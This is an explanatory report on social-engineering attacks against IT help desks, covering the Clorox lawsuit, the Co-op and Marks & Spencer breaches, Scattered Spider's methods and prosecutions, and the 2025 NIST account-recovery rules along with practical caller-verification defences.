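| FIDO/WebAuthn, or smart cards and similar certificates | Resistant | Not applicable | Not applicable |
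| One-time codes from an app or token, or push with number matching | Vulnerable | Resistant | Not applicable |
| Push without number matching | Not listed | Vulnerable | Not applicable |
| Codes by text message or voice call | Vulnerable | Not listed | Vulnerable |

Plain push prompts have no entry, but they are still a risk, since ReliaQuest's employee approved one after entering a password on a fake page. Text messages come last partly because an attacker can persuade a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card. This is also social engineering, but a phone company employee approves the request, and the victim has no chance to refuse it.

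CISA recommends number matching for organisations that can't adopt phishing-resistant sign-in immediately. It acknowledges that older systems may not support the new method, staff may resist it, and an employer may struggle to train and enrol everyone at once. It suggests that organisations might enrol help-desk workers and system administrators first. Smart cards also offer strong protection, but they suit large organisations that already manage identities carefully. When CISA published its advice, the Office of Management and Budget already required US federal agencies to adopt phishing-resistant methods.

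The advice had hardly changed by 2026. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, told Computer Weekly's *Wave of ShinyHunters vishing attacks spreading fast* that security keys and passkeys resist social engineering in ways that push prompts and text messages do not. Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names* reports that Cisco Talos found weak authentication or MFA in 33% of the incidents it handled in the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers only organisations that needed help with an incident, so it doesn't measure how many employers in general have adopted phishing-resistant sign-in.

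### Callers posing as the help desk

In the same quarter, Cisco Talos handled several cases in which attackers pretended to be IT support. The attackers contacted employees by phone, email and Microsoft Teams, a workplace messaging service, and talked them into starting remote-access sessions. The group's report, *IR trends Q3 2026* (Johnson, 2026), lists phishing as the most common way in and finance and public administration as the joint most-targeted industries. Help Net Security reports that phishing accounted for 37% of the incidents with a known entry point, down from more than 50% in the previous quarter.

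Johnson told Help Net Security that the people the callers contacted varied both between organisations and within them. The callers did not concentrate on executives or administrators, which suggests that they wanted any employee who would let them in. Extra protection limited to senior staff would have missed many of the targets.

The callers also didn't need much inside knowledge. They appeared to know names and email addresses, used identities that resembled those of real help-desk staff, and understood in general how IT support works. Johnson saw no clear evidence that they had studied particular companies or victims in depth. According to Markovic, the callers that Microsoft tracked seem to have prepared more, gathering details about staff and company structure from public sources such as professional networking sites. In both campaigns, though, the attackers could have found most of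 what they needed without breaking into anything.

One of the victims called a fake support number displayed in a browser pop-up. The pop-up didn't imitate the victim's employer. Training that only warns people about incoming calls would not cover this case. A safer rule is to contact support through a number or page that the employer has given out in advance, whoever starts the conversation.

Remote access also gets around the defence that ReliaQuest credits. An attacker who controls an employee's laptop is working from a trusted device, and the employee may already have completed the phishing-resistant sign-in to the applications the attacker wants. In one of the Talos cases, a caller persuaded a user to start a remote-help session, and the incident ended in ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. The attackers also spent several days copying data out. Talos could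 not confirm what the caller had said. An employer can reduce this risk by blocking remote-help software that its own support staff don't use.

Talos recommends replacing push prompts and text messages with phishing-resistant authentication, and keeping at least 90 days of central logs with copies stored off each device. Missing or inadequate logs were a problem in more than 40% of its cases, partly because attackers had deleted them. Records matter even more when the first contact is on a personal phone that the employer doesn't manage. Markovic reports that in several cases Microsoft reviewed, the only lead was an employee's memory of the call or text.

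Talos also advises employers to require help-desk verification before anyone can add a new sign-in method to an account. Attackers often add one after a successful call. In Microsoft's cases they added a phone number or an authenticator app to the stolen account and, as at Cisco, kept their access after the original session ended. With help-desk verification, an attacker with a short-lived session would have to get past a second person to keep access, though that person would still have to tell the employee from an impostor.

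## Clorox, 2023: the disputed help-desk resets

In August 2023 an intruder got into the network of Clorox, the American household products maker, and the company had to take its systems offline. Clorox says the intruder simply phoned its help desk, which the IT services company Cognizant ran, and asked for new passwords. Clorox sued Cognizant for $380 million in a California state court on 22 July 2025.

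Almost all the evidence about the calls comes from Clorox, which wrote its complaint to win damages and left some details out of the public version. The latest reported ruling, in March 2026, did not decide whether the calls happened as Clorox describes.

### The calls that Clorox alleges

The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* gives the alleged sequence for 11 August 2023:

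1. The caller asked for a new password for an employee's account with Okta, the sign-in service. The help-desk worker asked the caller to connect to the VPN. The caller claimed to have no password for that either, and the worker reset both.
2. The caller said that the employee's Microsoft MFA was not working, and the worker reset that too.
3. In a second call, the caller asked for another reset of the same Microsoft MFA and got it.
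4. In a third call, the caller had the Okta login reset again. The help desk also agreed to change the phone number that received the employee's sign-in codes by text message.
5. The caller then targeted a second employee, who worked in IT security, and in two more calls had the Okta and Microsoft MFA on that account reset.

Clorox alleges that nobody verified the caller's identity during the calls about the first employee, and that the same tactics worked for the second, whose account gave the intruder privileged access to the network. The caller needed the MFA resets because a new password alone would not have let them in.

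The worker seems to have treated the request as routine. According to CPO Magazine's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for Alleged IT Help Desk Failures*, the caller blamed the MFA trouble on "an old phone", and the worker offered to stay on the line while the caller tried the temporary password.

Reports of the complaint differ on the number of calls. CPO Magazine counts three over two days, while Business Today (2025) mentions two, both about the same employee. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that Clorox included three partial transcripts. The full recordings could contain questions or explanations that the transcripts omit, although Clorox's claim that no check took place would then be easy to disprove.

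### The procedure Clorox says it supplied

Clorox says it had told Cognizant never to reset anyone's login without first verifying who they were. Under a procedure Clorox updated in January 2023, help-desk workers were to send callers to MyID, a tool that verifies employees and lets them reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, the worker had to ask for the name of the caller's manager and a second identifier, which The Record describes as the caller's username and CPO Magazine as a MyID number.

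After a reset, the worker was supposed to email the employee and the employee's manager. Clorox alleges that nobody sent these emails, which could have exposed the first reset before the caller asked for more. The manager's copy was probably more useful, since an intruder who controls an employee's account may be able to read and delete email sent to it.

Clorox also says its service-desk manager met Cognizant's managers every week, and Cognizant's internal notes from February 2023 marked the help-desk staff as "educated" on the new process. If so, Cognizant can't easily argue that it had never heard of the process. But the notes would show only that staff had received instruction, and Clorox could have learned more about whether staff followed it by placing test calls or listening to a sample of recordings.

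The fallback check looks weak even when a worker carries it out, because other people may know both answers. The 2025 US standard for account recovery requires stronger evidence. But the fallback would at least have required the caller to know something about the employee, and according to Clorox, the caller did not need to know anything.

### The damage and the claim

Clorox says it discovered the intruder after three hours. It tried to contain the attack but eventually took all its systems offline, paused manufacturing, and processed orders by hand. Products ran short in stores, and the company reported 6% lower sales volume over the following six months.

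Clorox says it spent $49 million on repairs, so most of its $380 million claim is for other losses, mainly lost business. Clorox also wants punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Insurers have paid Clorox $100 million for the attack, so its net loss is less than $380 million unless that figure already subtracts the payment.

Some of the alleged harm came after the calls. Clorox says Cognizant was slow to shut off the affected accounts and reinstall security tools. It also says Cognizant claimed it could not restore certain databases, which another contractor later restored. If a court accepted these claims but rejected the ones about the calls, Cognizant could still owe damages for making the attack worse.

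The attacker's identity remains uncertain. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) attributes the attack to Scattered Spider, a group known for deceiving help desks by phone, but The Record reports that no group has claimed it. The Record also reports that Clorox has never confirmed whether the attack involved ransomware, though CPO Magazine treats ransomware as part of the company's account.

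### Who answers for an outsourced reset

Cognizant replied in a press statement that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had "reasonably performed". It said it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity, and it called Clorox's internal defences "inept". Cognizant did not address the recorded calls in the passages that news outlets quoted.

Clorox, by contrast, claims that Cognizant's job was to help "guard the proverbial front door", according to SecurityWeek. Business Today reports that the companies' 2013 agreement covered identity management as well as the service desk.

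Cognizant could be responsible for the resets even if it is right about the limits of its contract. A contractor that restores access to accounts decides who gets in, even if another team runs the firewalls and watches for intruders. Clorox could also bear some responsibility for how far the intruder got, even if its account of every call is correct. It apparently let the help desk that served ordinary staff reset the login of an IT-security employee with privileged access. A separate process for such accounts would have made the intrusion harder.

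The contract also affects how much Clorox can recover. *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a note by the law firm Hunton on a ruling in the case, explains that the 2013 agreement capped damages and excluded consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost sales). The cap did not apply to gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) or to certain duties concerning data. Clorox therefore has good reason to argue that the alleged resets were worse than an ordinary mistake.

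Hunton reports that the court declined to strike Clorox's $380 million claim at the outset and refused to treat the handling of passwords and MFA as low-level administrative work. Atkins (2026), in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, reported on 25 March that the judge had dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but kept most of the suit. At this stage a court decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if true, so Clorox still has to prove them.

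According to National Law Review, the California Supreme Court said in a separate dispute that parties to a contract may be able to release each other from liability for ordinary negligence, but not for gross negligence or wilful conduct.

There is a reasonable case for enforcing caps on contractors' liability. A company that prices a contract for answering support calls may never have agreed to insure its client against a shutdown, and almost any costly mistake looks extreme afterwards. But if the cap covered even a complete failure to check callers, the contractor would have much less reason to make sure its workers checked them. Hunton expects the ruling to worry service providers and thinks the resulting pressure could matter more in settlement talks than whether the cap is ultimately enforced.

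Clorox and Cognizant needed to know before the attack whether workers were following the rule. When a client writes a rule and a contractor's employees apply it, each company can assume that the other is checking. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Clorox Lawsuit Underscores the Legal Risks in Cybersecurity Outsourcing* (2025), the lawyer Marcus Burnside asks whether Cognizant had a way to implement Clorox's new procedures, whether Clorox could confirm that it had, and whether the right people at both companies knew about the change.

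### Why support workers tend to help

Managers commonly judge help-desk staff by how quickly they finish calls, how many problems they solve on the first attempt and how satisfied callers are. A worker who insists on a difficult identity check may do worse on all three.

BeyondMachines' *Clorox sues Cognizant over 2023 cyberattack* likewise attributes the danger to pressure to please callers and close cases fast, but cites no data. The experiments by Bullée and colleagues tested how employees respond to a stranger's requests, but did not vary support staff's performance targets. Such pressure could plausibly explain why a worker might skip a check, but nothing in the reported allegations links it to the Clorox calls.

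The rarity of false callers adds to the pressure on help-desk workers. They hear complaints at once when they refuse a genuine employee, who may lose half a day's work, but they may never learn that they turned away an impostor. Helping everyone who calls can therefore look like good service for years, until the first serious attack.

Even suspicious requests usually come from genuine employees. In an invented example, 10 of every 100,000 people who ask for a reset are impostors, and 9 of those 10 want both a new password and a new second factor. If 5% of the genuine callers also need both, perhaps because they have just replaced a phone, that adds about 5,000 people. Only about 1 in 560 of the callers who ask for both is then an impostor. The example shows why a worker's suspicion is a poor substitute for a check that applies to everyone.

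Clorox argues that the report of broken MFA should have been a warning sign. The later requests seem more suspicious, because few genuine employees need the same second factor reset twice in a day and then a new phone number. Since different help-desk workers may answer each call, a worker can notice this pattern only if the earlier calls appear in the employee's record. Software could count the resets and refer a second request on the same day to a supervisor.

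Checking callers is cheap for the organisation as a whole. If each check takes two minutes of a worker's time at $30 an hour, 100,000 checks cost $100,000. At 100,000 calls a year, Clorox's claimed repair bill of $49 million would pay for 490 years of checks. This estimate excludes the callers' time and the work that genuine employees lose when they fail a check. But even at ten times the cost, the checks would pay for themselves if they prevented one such attack every 49 years.

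If a help-desk contractor receives a fixed fee, it pays for the extra two minutes of checking, while its client avoids most of the loss from an attack. Liability for gross negligence shifts some of that loss to the contractor. The client can also pay for the time spent on checks and stop counting it against the workers. In CPO Magazine, Darren James of Specops Software urges help-desk contractors to make verification mandatory and offer self-service resets that work on any device. He has a commercial interest in that advice because Specops sells password-reset products, but a self-service tool does at least remove the worker's temptation to make an exception.

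### A missing check and approval fatigue

The contractor at Uber approved a sign-in after a series of prompts, whereas Clorox alleges that help-desk workers did not use their procedure for verifying callers' identities. Calling this approval fatigue would require evidence that these workers had once checked callers more carefully. Clorox's reported allegations describe a single attack and do not show that the checks had become less careful over time.

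The workers may have been tired or used to routine resets. They may also have misunderstood the rule, thought nobody enforced it, or never checked callers at all. Call recordings from earlier months could help distinguish these explanations. If the workers checked callers early in a shift but not later, fatigue would be a good explanation. If they rarely checked anyone, training, supervision or performance targets would be more likely causes.

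Fewer calls and shorter shifts might help tired workers, but they would do little for a team that never verifies callers. Software can prevent that failure by locking the reset button until the caller passes verification through MyID or a similar tool. Any override should need a second person's approval, because a worker who can bypass the lock alone will face the same pressure to help. The lock would not stop an impostor who can pass verification, a problem in the 2025 attacks on the British retailers Co-op and Marks & Spencer.

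## Co-op and Marks & Spencer, 2025: impersonating employees

In April 2025 attackers took over an employee's account at Co-op, a member-owned British retailer, by answering its security questions. Eight days earlier, attackers had also used impersonation to enter the network of the retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S). Co-op's shops and online business kept running, while M&S stopped selling clothing and homeware online for six weeks and expected to lose about £300 million in profit.

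The companies' accounts come from the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the transcripts of a hearing on 8 July 2025. Both companies had reason to present their responses favourably, and M&S withheld some details because police were still investigating.

### Co-op: from the reset to the recovery

Rob Elsey, Co-op's chief digital information officer, told MPs that the attackers impersonated a colleague and answered several security questions to get the account reset. He agreed with an MP who compared this to someone phoning IT under a false name and asking for a new password. Co-op did check the attackers' answers, whereas Clorox's help desk allegedly made no check. Elsey did not say what the questions were or how the attackers knew the answers.

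About an hour after the reset, on Friday 25 April, the attackers began misusing the account. Co-op's security systems detected this within minutes, restricted the account and alerted staff, who spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts and trying to limit what the attackers could do. By Sunday, staff had restricted the VPN and other remote access, which also stopped some employees from working remotely.

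The attackers still had a foothold in the network. On Thursday 1 May, software inside it tried to contact a website the attackers controlled, which is how ransomware would normally arrive. Co-op's defences blocked known dangerous addresses, but the network was contacting websites about 4,000 times a minute. Elsey's team could not be sure that the list of dangerous addresses was complete, so it stopped all communication in that part of the network.

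The team then found that the intrusion had spread to several of the main controllers, which manage the network. They rebuilt about 40 key pieces of equipment, kept the block in place for about a week, and restored service after about 14 days.

During those two weeks Co-op used backup procedures to order food for its shops, and its distribution centres went back to manual work. Many funeral staff kept records on paper. The legal services business stopped taking on new clients because all its staff logged in through systems that Elsey's team had locked down. Managers also had to decide which shops to supply first, since customers in parts of the Highlands and islands have no other shop nearby.

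The attackers had already copied members' names, addresses, contact details and dates of birth. Co-op established this on Friday 2 May, a week after the break-in, and announced it the same day. Dominic Kendal-Ward, the company's general counsel, said it had not paid a ransom or communicated with the attackers. He gave MPs no figure for the total cost. Co-op had chosen not to insure specifically against such an attack and did not expect to recover much from insurers.

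### What M&S disclosed

M&S chairman Archie Norman told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attackers got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation". They posed as a particular person and had that person's details. The entry also involved a third party, which he did not name.

This would fit an impersonator's call to an outsourced help desk, but Norman did not say that was what happened. He also did not say whom the attackers impersonated, whom they deceived, or what part the third party played. He said M&S knew exactly how the attackers had got in and had told Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA). He declined to say whether M&S had paid a ransom.

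M&S discovered the intruders in the late afternoon of Saturday 19 April, on the Easter weekend, about two days after they got in. The attackers first contacted the company about a week after their entry. Like Co-op, M&S shut down systems itself to protect them. Its corporate affairs director said that more than half of its systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack.

Retail Insight Network, a trade publication, reports that online clothing and homeware sales stopped for six weeks. M&S normally makes a third of its clothing and homeware sales online, and Norman said each week without online sales cost roughly £10 million in profit. Six weeks at that rate would be about £60 million, a fifth of the £300 million. The rest presumably came from the slow recovery of the online business, disrupted food deliveries and extra work, but Norman did not break the figure down.

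The £300 million was an early estimate, before any insurance payment or savings. It was about a third of the £870 million that Norman gave as M&S's profit before the attack. The company had doubled its insurance cover the previous year and expected its claim to take about 18 months.

### How much early detection explains

Co-op noticed its attackers about an hour after the reset, while M&S took about two days from the first entry. In two days, undetected intruders can map a network, take over more accounts and copy data. Kendal-Ward said that detecting the attack within hours allowed Co-op to prevent ransomware and serious damage.

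But the first alert did not stop the attackers from taking members' data, and Co-op was still finding their software six days later. Early detection probably helped most by giving Co-op time to bring in forensic specialists and watch the network closely, so staff were ready to disconnect part of it when the software tried to contact the attackers.

The layout of Co-op's network probably mattered at least as much. Its online services and payment systems were separate from the part the attackers entered. M&S had a mix of old and new systems with many connections between them, which Norman said made the network harder to divide into compartments. Even if Co-op had taken two days to notice the intruders, its online sales might well have continued.

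The attacks also disrupted different parts of the two businesses. M&S lost a major sales channel, while Co-op lost systems for moving food to its shops, which staff could partly do by hand. Both companies chose to shut down systems, so the length of the disruption partly reflects how cautious they were.

A warning from M&S does not seem to explain Co-op's quick response. Norman said M&S had shared details of the attack with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-security agency, and he hoped the agency had alerted Co-op. Elsey said Co-op did not know M&S had been attacked when the attack on Co-op began, although Kendal-Ward added that Co-op knew from the media about some disruption at M&S. The companies exchanged information only after Co-op had contained its attack.

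The attackers' activity on the account, rather than the reset itself, triggered Co-op's alert, so attackers who behaved more like the real employee could have stayed hidden for longer. An organisation can look for earlier signs, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar device soon after a reset, and can block newly reset accounts from administrator tools for a day. Most employees would hardly notice the block, but an attacker would have to wait or risk setting off an alert.

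### Scattered Spider and its approach to help desks

News reports often attribute both attacks to Scattered Spider, the English-speaking group also suspected in the Clorox attack. According to ITPro's *Alleged Scattered Spider hacker snared in Finland, extradited to US*, the group has claimed responsibility for them. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Alleged Scattered Spider Member Extradited to US* describes it as a loose association without a single leader, so attributing an attack to the group does little to identify the people who carried it out.

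Norman was more cautious than the news reports about who was responsible. He said that attackers never sign their work "Scattered Spider" and that M&S relied on security advisers, who recognise attackers by their methods. Methods are fairly weak evidence of identity, because other criminals can copy ones that work. Norman also believed that DragonForce, a ransomware operation, took part.

The most detailed official description of the group is FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory they updated on 29 July 2025 with agencies from the UK, Canada and Australia. It doesn't name Co-op or M&S, and it mentions attacks on British organisations only as press speculation. It reports, citing trusted third parties, that the group had recently used DragonForce's ransomware. That fits Norman's account but doesn't prove who attacked M&S.

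According to the advisory, Scattered Spider targets large companies and their contracted help desks. Its members used to begin by sending phishing messages to many people at once. They have also posed as IT staff and sent repeated push prompts. The 2025 update adds that they pose as employees to persuade help-desk workers to reset a password and move the second factor to a device the attackers control.

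They choose these employees with some care, using business websites to work out people's jobs and often gathering personal details about those with elevated access. By contrast, the callers that Cisco Talos described in 2026 seemed willing to try almost any employee. The difference makes sense because someone who impersonates an employee to the help desk can decide in advance whose access to steal.

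After getting in, the attackers register their own second factor and often search the company's email and chat for signs that anyone has noticed them. They also frequently join the calls where staff plan their response. A security team that discovers a fraudulent reset therefore needs to coordinate somewhere the attackers can't reach and confirm who is on the call.

The FBI and CISA recommend phishing-resistant sign-in, training against fraudulent calls, and monitoring for sign-ins that look risky. Their list includes no procedure for checking a caller who asks for a reset, which is surprising given the methods they describe. They do refer readers to separate advice from the NCSC.

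### Why security questions fail

Security questions share a weakness with Clorox's fallback check: other people, including the help desk's own staff, may know the answers.

According to the FBI and CISA, Scattered Spider obtains such information by buying employees' logins on criminal marketplaces and by searching social media, leaked databases and commercial data services for personal details. The attackers also find out what a help desk requires for a reset, then call employees and help desks to gather those details about the person they want to impersonate. They ask for the reset only after these calls.

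The earlier calls may seem harmless, but attackers can learn even from a failed attempt which question to prepare for. A help desk can record failed attempts and stop further resets by phone, but this also locks out genuine employees who have forgotten their answers.

Asking more questions may help less than it seems to. Suppose a help desk asks three questions, and an attacker has a 10% chance of knowing each answer. If the answers leak independently, the chance of knowing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But if all three appear in the same leaked staff file, an attacker who knows one answer knows the others, and the chance remains 1 in 10.

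Norman said that 50,000 people work on M&S's systems. Among that many people, the attacker in this invented example could impersonate about 50 if the answers leaked separately and about 5,000 if they leaked together. He needs only one, preferably someone with useful access.

Leaked answers also stay useful for years, because an employee can change a stolen password but not her date of birth. Each theft of personal data gives criminals more material for the next impersonation. For example, the details that Co-op's attackers copied could help someone answer a member's security questions at another company.

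An organisation can avoid the problem by checking people's identities in person. After an attack in 2024, all 27,000 Transport for London employees had to go to an office for a password reset, according to the National Crime Agency's *Two sentenced for hacking Transport for London*. An impostor who knows the answers to the security questions would fail such a check, but few employers could demand an office visit for every forgotten password. The 2025 US standard for account recovery sets out other replacements for security questions.

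### Arrests and convictions

On 10 July 2025, two days after the parliamentary hearing, police arrested four people over the attacks on M&S, Co-op and the London department store Harrods. The National Crime Agency said they were two 19-year-old men, a 17-year-old boy and a 20-year-old woman. It suspected them of computer misuse, blackmail, money laundering and taking part in organised crime.

The agency did not name them. Krebs (2025), in *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group*, identified Owen Flowers as one of the four, citing unnamed sources. An arrest shows only that police suspect someone, and the convictions described below were for other crimes.

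Flowers, 18, and Thalha Jubair, 20, pleaded guilty on 22 June 2026 to the attack on TfL, which reportedly cost TfL £29 million. On 16 July a court sentenced each of them to five and a half years in prison. The National Crime Agency describes both as leading members of Scattered Spider. Jubair is also wanted in the United States, where prosecutors allege that he and other members were involved in 120 intrusions affecting 47 American organisations, and that victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms, according to *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026).

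The United States has pursued other alleged members. In 2026 Finland extradited Peter Stokes, 19, whom prosecutors accuse of helping to break into a luxury jewellery retailer and demand about $8 million. The charges were unproven when he was extradited. ITPro reports that the retailer did not pay but lost at least $2 million. Noah Urban, whom reports describe as a core member, was sentenced to ten years in prison after pleading guilty to conspiracy and wire fraud, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

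On 17 November 2026 a US court sentenced Tyler Buchanan, a 24-year-old from Dundee, to six years in prison. The US Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison for Hacking* (2026) says he conspired to break into at least a dozen companies using fraudulent text messages and to steal more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency from individuals. *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme* (Martin, 2026) links him to Scattered Spider.

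The National Crime Agency claims that its action against Flowers and Jubair "effectively halted" the group's criminal activity. It cites Microsoft in support, but Microsoft concluded only that the arrests had materially reduced the group's ability to operate. The agency also accepts that other criminals may go on using the group's name.

British retailers still face attacks. In October 2026 H&M, Asos and the owner of the fashion brand Hobbs were investigating possible break-ins, according to LBC's *Cyber attacks*. ShinyHunters, the group that claimed the ReliaQuest attack, reportedly claimed to have breached H&M too. H&M said it had found no sign that anyone had accessed its data.

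## The 2025 US standard for account recovery

An account is only as secure as the easiest way to recover it. An employee may sign in with a cryptographic key that a fake login page can't use, but an attacker can still get into her account if the help desk will replace the key for any caller who can name her manager.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its account recovery rules in July 2025. Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, call recovery the weak point of many sign-in systems. This is partly because call centres are expensive, so organisations fall back on cheaper and often less secure checks. Social engineering is also a risk whenever a person helps with the recovery.

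The document, Special Publication 800-63B-4, sets requirements for US federal information systems other than national security systems. Anyone else may choose whether to follow it, so a private employer doesn't have to comply unless it has agreed to in a contract.

### The permitted methods

An employee who has forgotten her password but can still sign in another way does not need account recovery under these rules. She signs in and adds a new password. Recovery is for someone who has lost what she needs to sign in at the required strength, and the standard recognises four general methods:

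- **Saved recovery code.** The employee receives a random code when she enrols and keeps it offline, perhaps on paper. It works once, and the system then issues a new one.
- **Issued recovery code.** The system sends a code of at least six digits to an address she registered earlier. The code expires after 10 minutes if it goes by text message or phone call, 24 hours by email, and 21 days by post within the contiguous United States.
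- **Recovery contact.** A trusted person she has named receives the code and passes it on. The system may allow an extra 24 hours for this.
- **Repeated identity proofing.** She repeats part of the identity check from when she opened the account, such as showing an official document.

A saved code contains at least 64 random bits, or about 18 quintillion possibilities, which is too many for an attacker to guess. Unlike a date of birth, it also doesn't appear in a leaked staff file. A six-digit code has only a million possibilities, so its security depends on expiring quickly and on a limit on wrong guesses.

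Security questions are not among the four methods, but Temoshok and colleagues explicitly ban them only when people are choosing passwords. The recovery rules let an organisation add its own method if it analyses the risk and documents the choice. A federal agency that still used security questions for recovery would therefore have to justify them in writing.

### How the requirements rise

The standard grades sign-in by strength, and the recovery requirements depend on the strongest sign-in that the account allows.

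| Strongest sign-in | What recovery requires |
|---|---|
| Level 1: one proof, such as a password | One recovery code, whether saved, issued or sent to a contact |
| Level 2: two different proofs | Two codes obtained by different methods, or one code plus a remaining proof such as the password, or repeated identity proofing |
| Level 3: two proofs, including a phishing-resistant key that cannot leave its device | The same as level 2, unless the person originally proved her identity at the highest level, in a supervised on-site session. She must then match the biometric record made at that session, such as a face or fingerprint |

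Two issued codes sent to different addresses don't count as different methods, so someone who controls both the employee's email and her phone number still needs something else.

However, a password plus a texted code is enough to recover an account at level 2, and many accounts at level 3. An attacker can steal the password and take over the employee's phone number, or call the employee and talk her into revealing both the password and the code. An account that normally requires a phishing-resistant key may therefore be open to phishing during recovery. An employer can close this gap by refusing texted codes for such accounts, but more people will then have to prove their identity again.

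Recovery can also be too strict. IDPro, a professional body for digital identity specialists, gives the example of Reddit, where a user who has lost her password, devices and backup codes loses the account for good. An employer can hardly lock its staff out permanently, but unlike Reddit, it can usually verify their identity in person.

### Notices to the account holder

Organisations must notify the account holder, or someone the holder has designated, of every recovery. They must support at least two notification addresses per account and send the notice to all of them except postal addresses. They must also send a letter when someone recovers a level 3 account, or when the only other address is the one that received the recovery code. In the second case, an attacker who controlled that address would otherwise receive both the code and the notice.

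The notice must explain what to do if the recipient did not request the recovery. This can shorten the time before someone reports a fraudulent reset, but it can't prevent one. A letter may take days to arrive, and an intruder could copy a lot of data in that time.

### The gap at the telephone help desk

The standard mentions help from a support agent as an example of a recovery method that an organisation may add. It doesn't specify what the agent should ask, which number to call back, or what to do with a caller who fails the check. An employer could therefore meet every rule for recovery codes without giving its telephone staff a procedure for checking callers.

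British guidance is also general. On 4 May 2025, soon after the attacks on Co-op and Marks & Spencer, two senior officials at the UK's NCSC, Ellison and Whitehouse, published *Incidents impacting retailers*. They urged organisations to review how help desks authenticate staff before resetting passwords, especially for accounts with extra privileges, but did not recommend a particular check. NCSC New Zealand's *Attack on the helpdesk* adds that help desks need clear criteria for resets, including what to do when a caller can't provide enough proof.

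The US health department's cyber-security centre, HC3, gives more specific advice. Its *Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector* (2024) describes callers who posed as finance employees and said their phones were broken. They passed the identity check with details such as the last four digits of a social security number and an employee ID. The help desk then registered a new device for them, and they used the access to divert payments. HC3 suggests calling the employee back, contacting her supervisor, or requiring her to appear in person.

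### Callbacks and managers

In a callback, the help-desk worker hangs up and calls the number already in the employee's record. This stops a caller who knows a lot about the employee but doesn't have her phone. A cloned voice doesn't help, because the caller would still have to answer a call to that number. The callback delays an employee with a working phone by a minute or two.

An employee who has lost her phone may have no other number on file, so requiring a callback could leave her locked out. Employers can reduce this problem by recording a second number in advance, such as a home or desk line.

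HC3 warns that an impostor may claim to be too busy to take a callback. A callback can also reach the wrong person. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider has convinced phone companies to transfer victims' numbers to SIM cards it holds. A thief may answer a stolen phone, or an attacker may have changed the number on file during an earlier call. Refusing to call any number added in the past few weeks would address the last of these problems.

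Confirmation by a manager is a stronger check than asking for the manager's name, which was part of Clorox's fallback procedure. The help-desk worker calls the manager at the number in the staff directory, and the manager contacts the employee and confirms the request. An impostor who only has facts about the employee can't easily get past this. But the employee has to wait until the manager is free, which could take days if the manager is on leave and has no deputy.

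The check fails if the manager says yes without speaking to the employee. Managers who receive many such requests may also develop approval fatigue. NCC Group, a security company, suggests a three-way video call in which the manager asks questions that only the employee could answer. The call makes the manager take part, although an attacker who has read the employee's messages may know some of the answers.

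### Identity documents, cloned voices and cloned faces

A help desk can also ask the employee to show an identity document on camera. Infosecurity Europe's *How to Defend Against IT Helpdesk Social Engineering Attacks* relays advice that help-desk staff should compare the caller with a photo on file, because software can now imitate voices accurately. This stops a caller who has only personal details and a convincing voice. A genuine employee can do this in a few minutes if she has a camera and her document, but she may have neither if her bag has gone missing.

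Google Cloud also recommends on-camera or in-person checks, at least for privileged accounts, but its list includes challenge questions. The callers in HC3's case had the answers ready, which is a good reason not to rely on such questions.

Forged documents and software that replaces the caller's face during the call can both defeat a video check. How often they would work against help desks is unclear. HC3 cites a survey of 7,000 people in which one in four had experienced a voice-cloning scam or knew someone who had. The survey gives some indication of how common people think the scams are, but it doesn't measure how often a clone fools a listener. Neither HC3 nor Infosecurity Europe gives a detection rate for support workers.

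NIST has become more cautious about automated checks. Temoshok and colleagues prohibit systems from using voice to verify identity, and they require face recognition systems to guard against fakes such as photos and masks. These rules don't cover a support worker's judgement, but a worker who accepts a caller because the voice sounds right is making a similar comparison, probably with less care.

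Even workers who were good at spotting fakes would make many mistakes. In a hypothetical example, 10 of every 100,000 callers are impostors using cloned faces. Workers detect 80% of the clones but wrongly suspect 2% of genuine employees, perhaps because of poor cameras. They would turn away 8 impostors and about 2,000 employees, and let 2 impostors through. A video call therefore works better alongside a check that doesn't depend on appearance, such as a callback.

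Meeting the employee in person defeats cloned voices and faces. HC3 reports that some hospitals require it for resets. A forged document might still fool the person at the desk, but the attacker has to travel and risk arrest. IDPro notes that physical checks in general don't eliminate fraud, but attacks on them are much harder to scale. The drawback is that a remote employee could lose a day's work to travel.

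### Delays and rules for administrators

A delay between approving a reset and restoring access gives the real employee time to see the notice and object. NIST accepts that recovery may involve long waits but sets no minimum, and neither HC3 nor the British and New Zealand agencies ask for one. An employer that wants this extra precaution would therefore have to design it itself.

With a four-hour delay, a locked-out employee would lose half a working day. A less disruptive version restores her email and calendar at once but blocks payroll changes, administrator tools and new sign-in methods until the next working day. This leaves some risk, because the attackers HC3 described used employees' email accounts to send payment instructions. Any delay also fails if nobody reads the notice, so it should run only during working hours and not expire over a holiday weekend.

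The advice is much stricter for the most powerful accounts. According to The Stack, Mandiant tells organisations to block telephone password resets for privileged accounts. It also advises them to treat any reset of an account that controls the whole network as a critical incident until proven otherwise, and to require an in-person, multipart or other high-assurance identity check. These measures prevent an attacker from taking over the network with one persuasive call.

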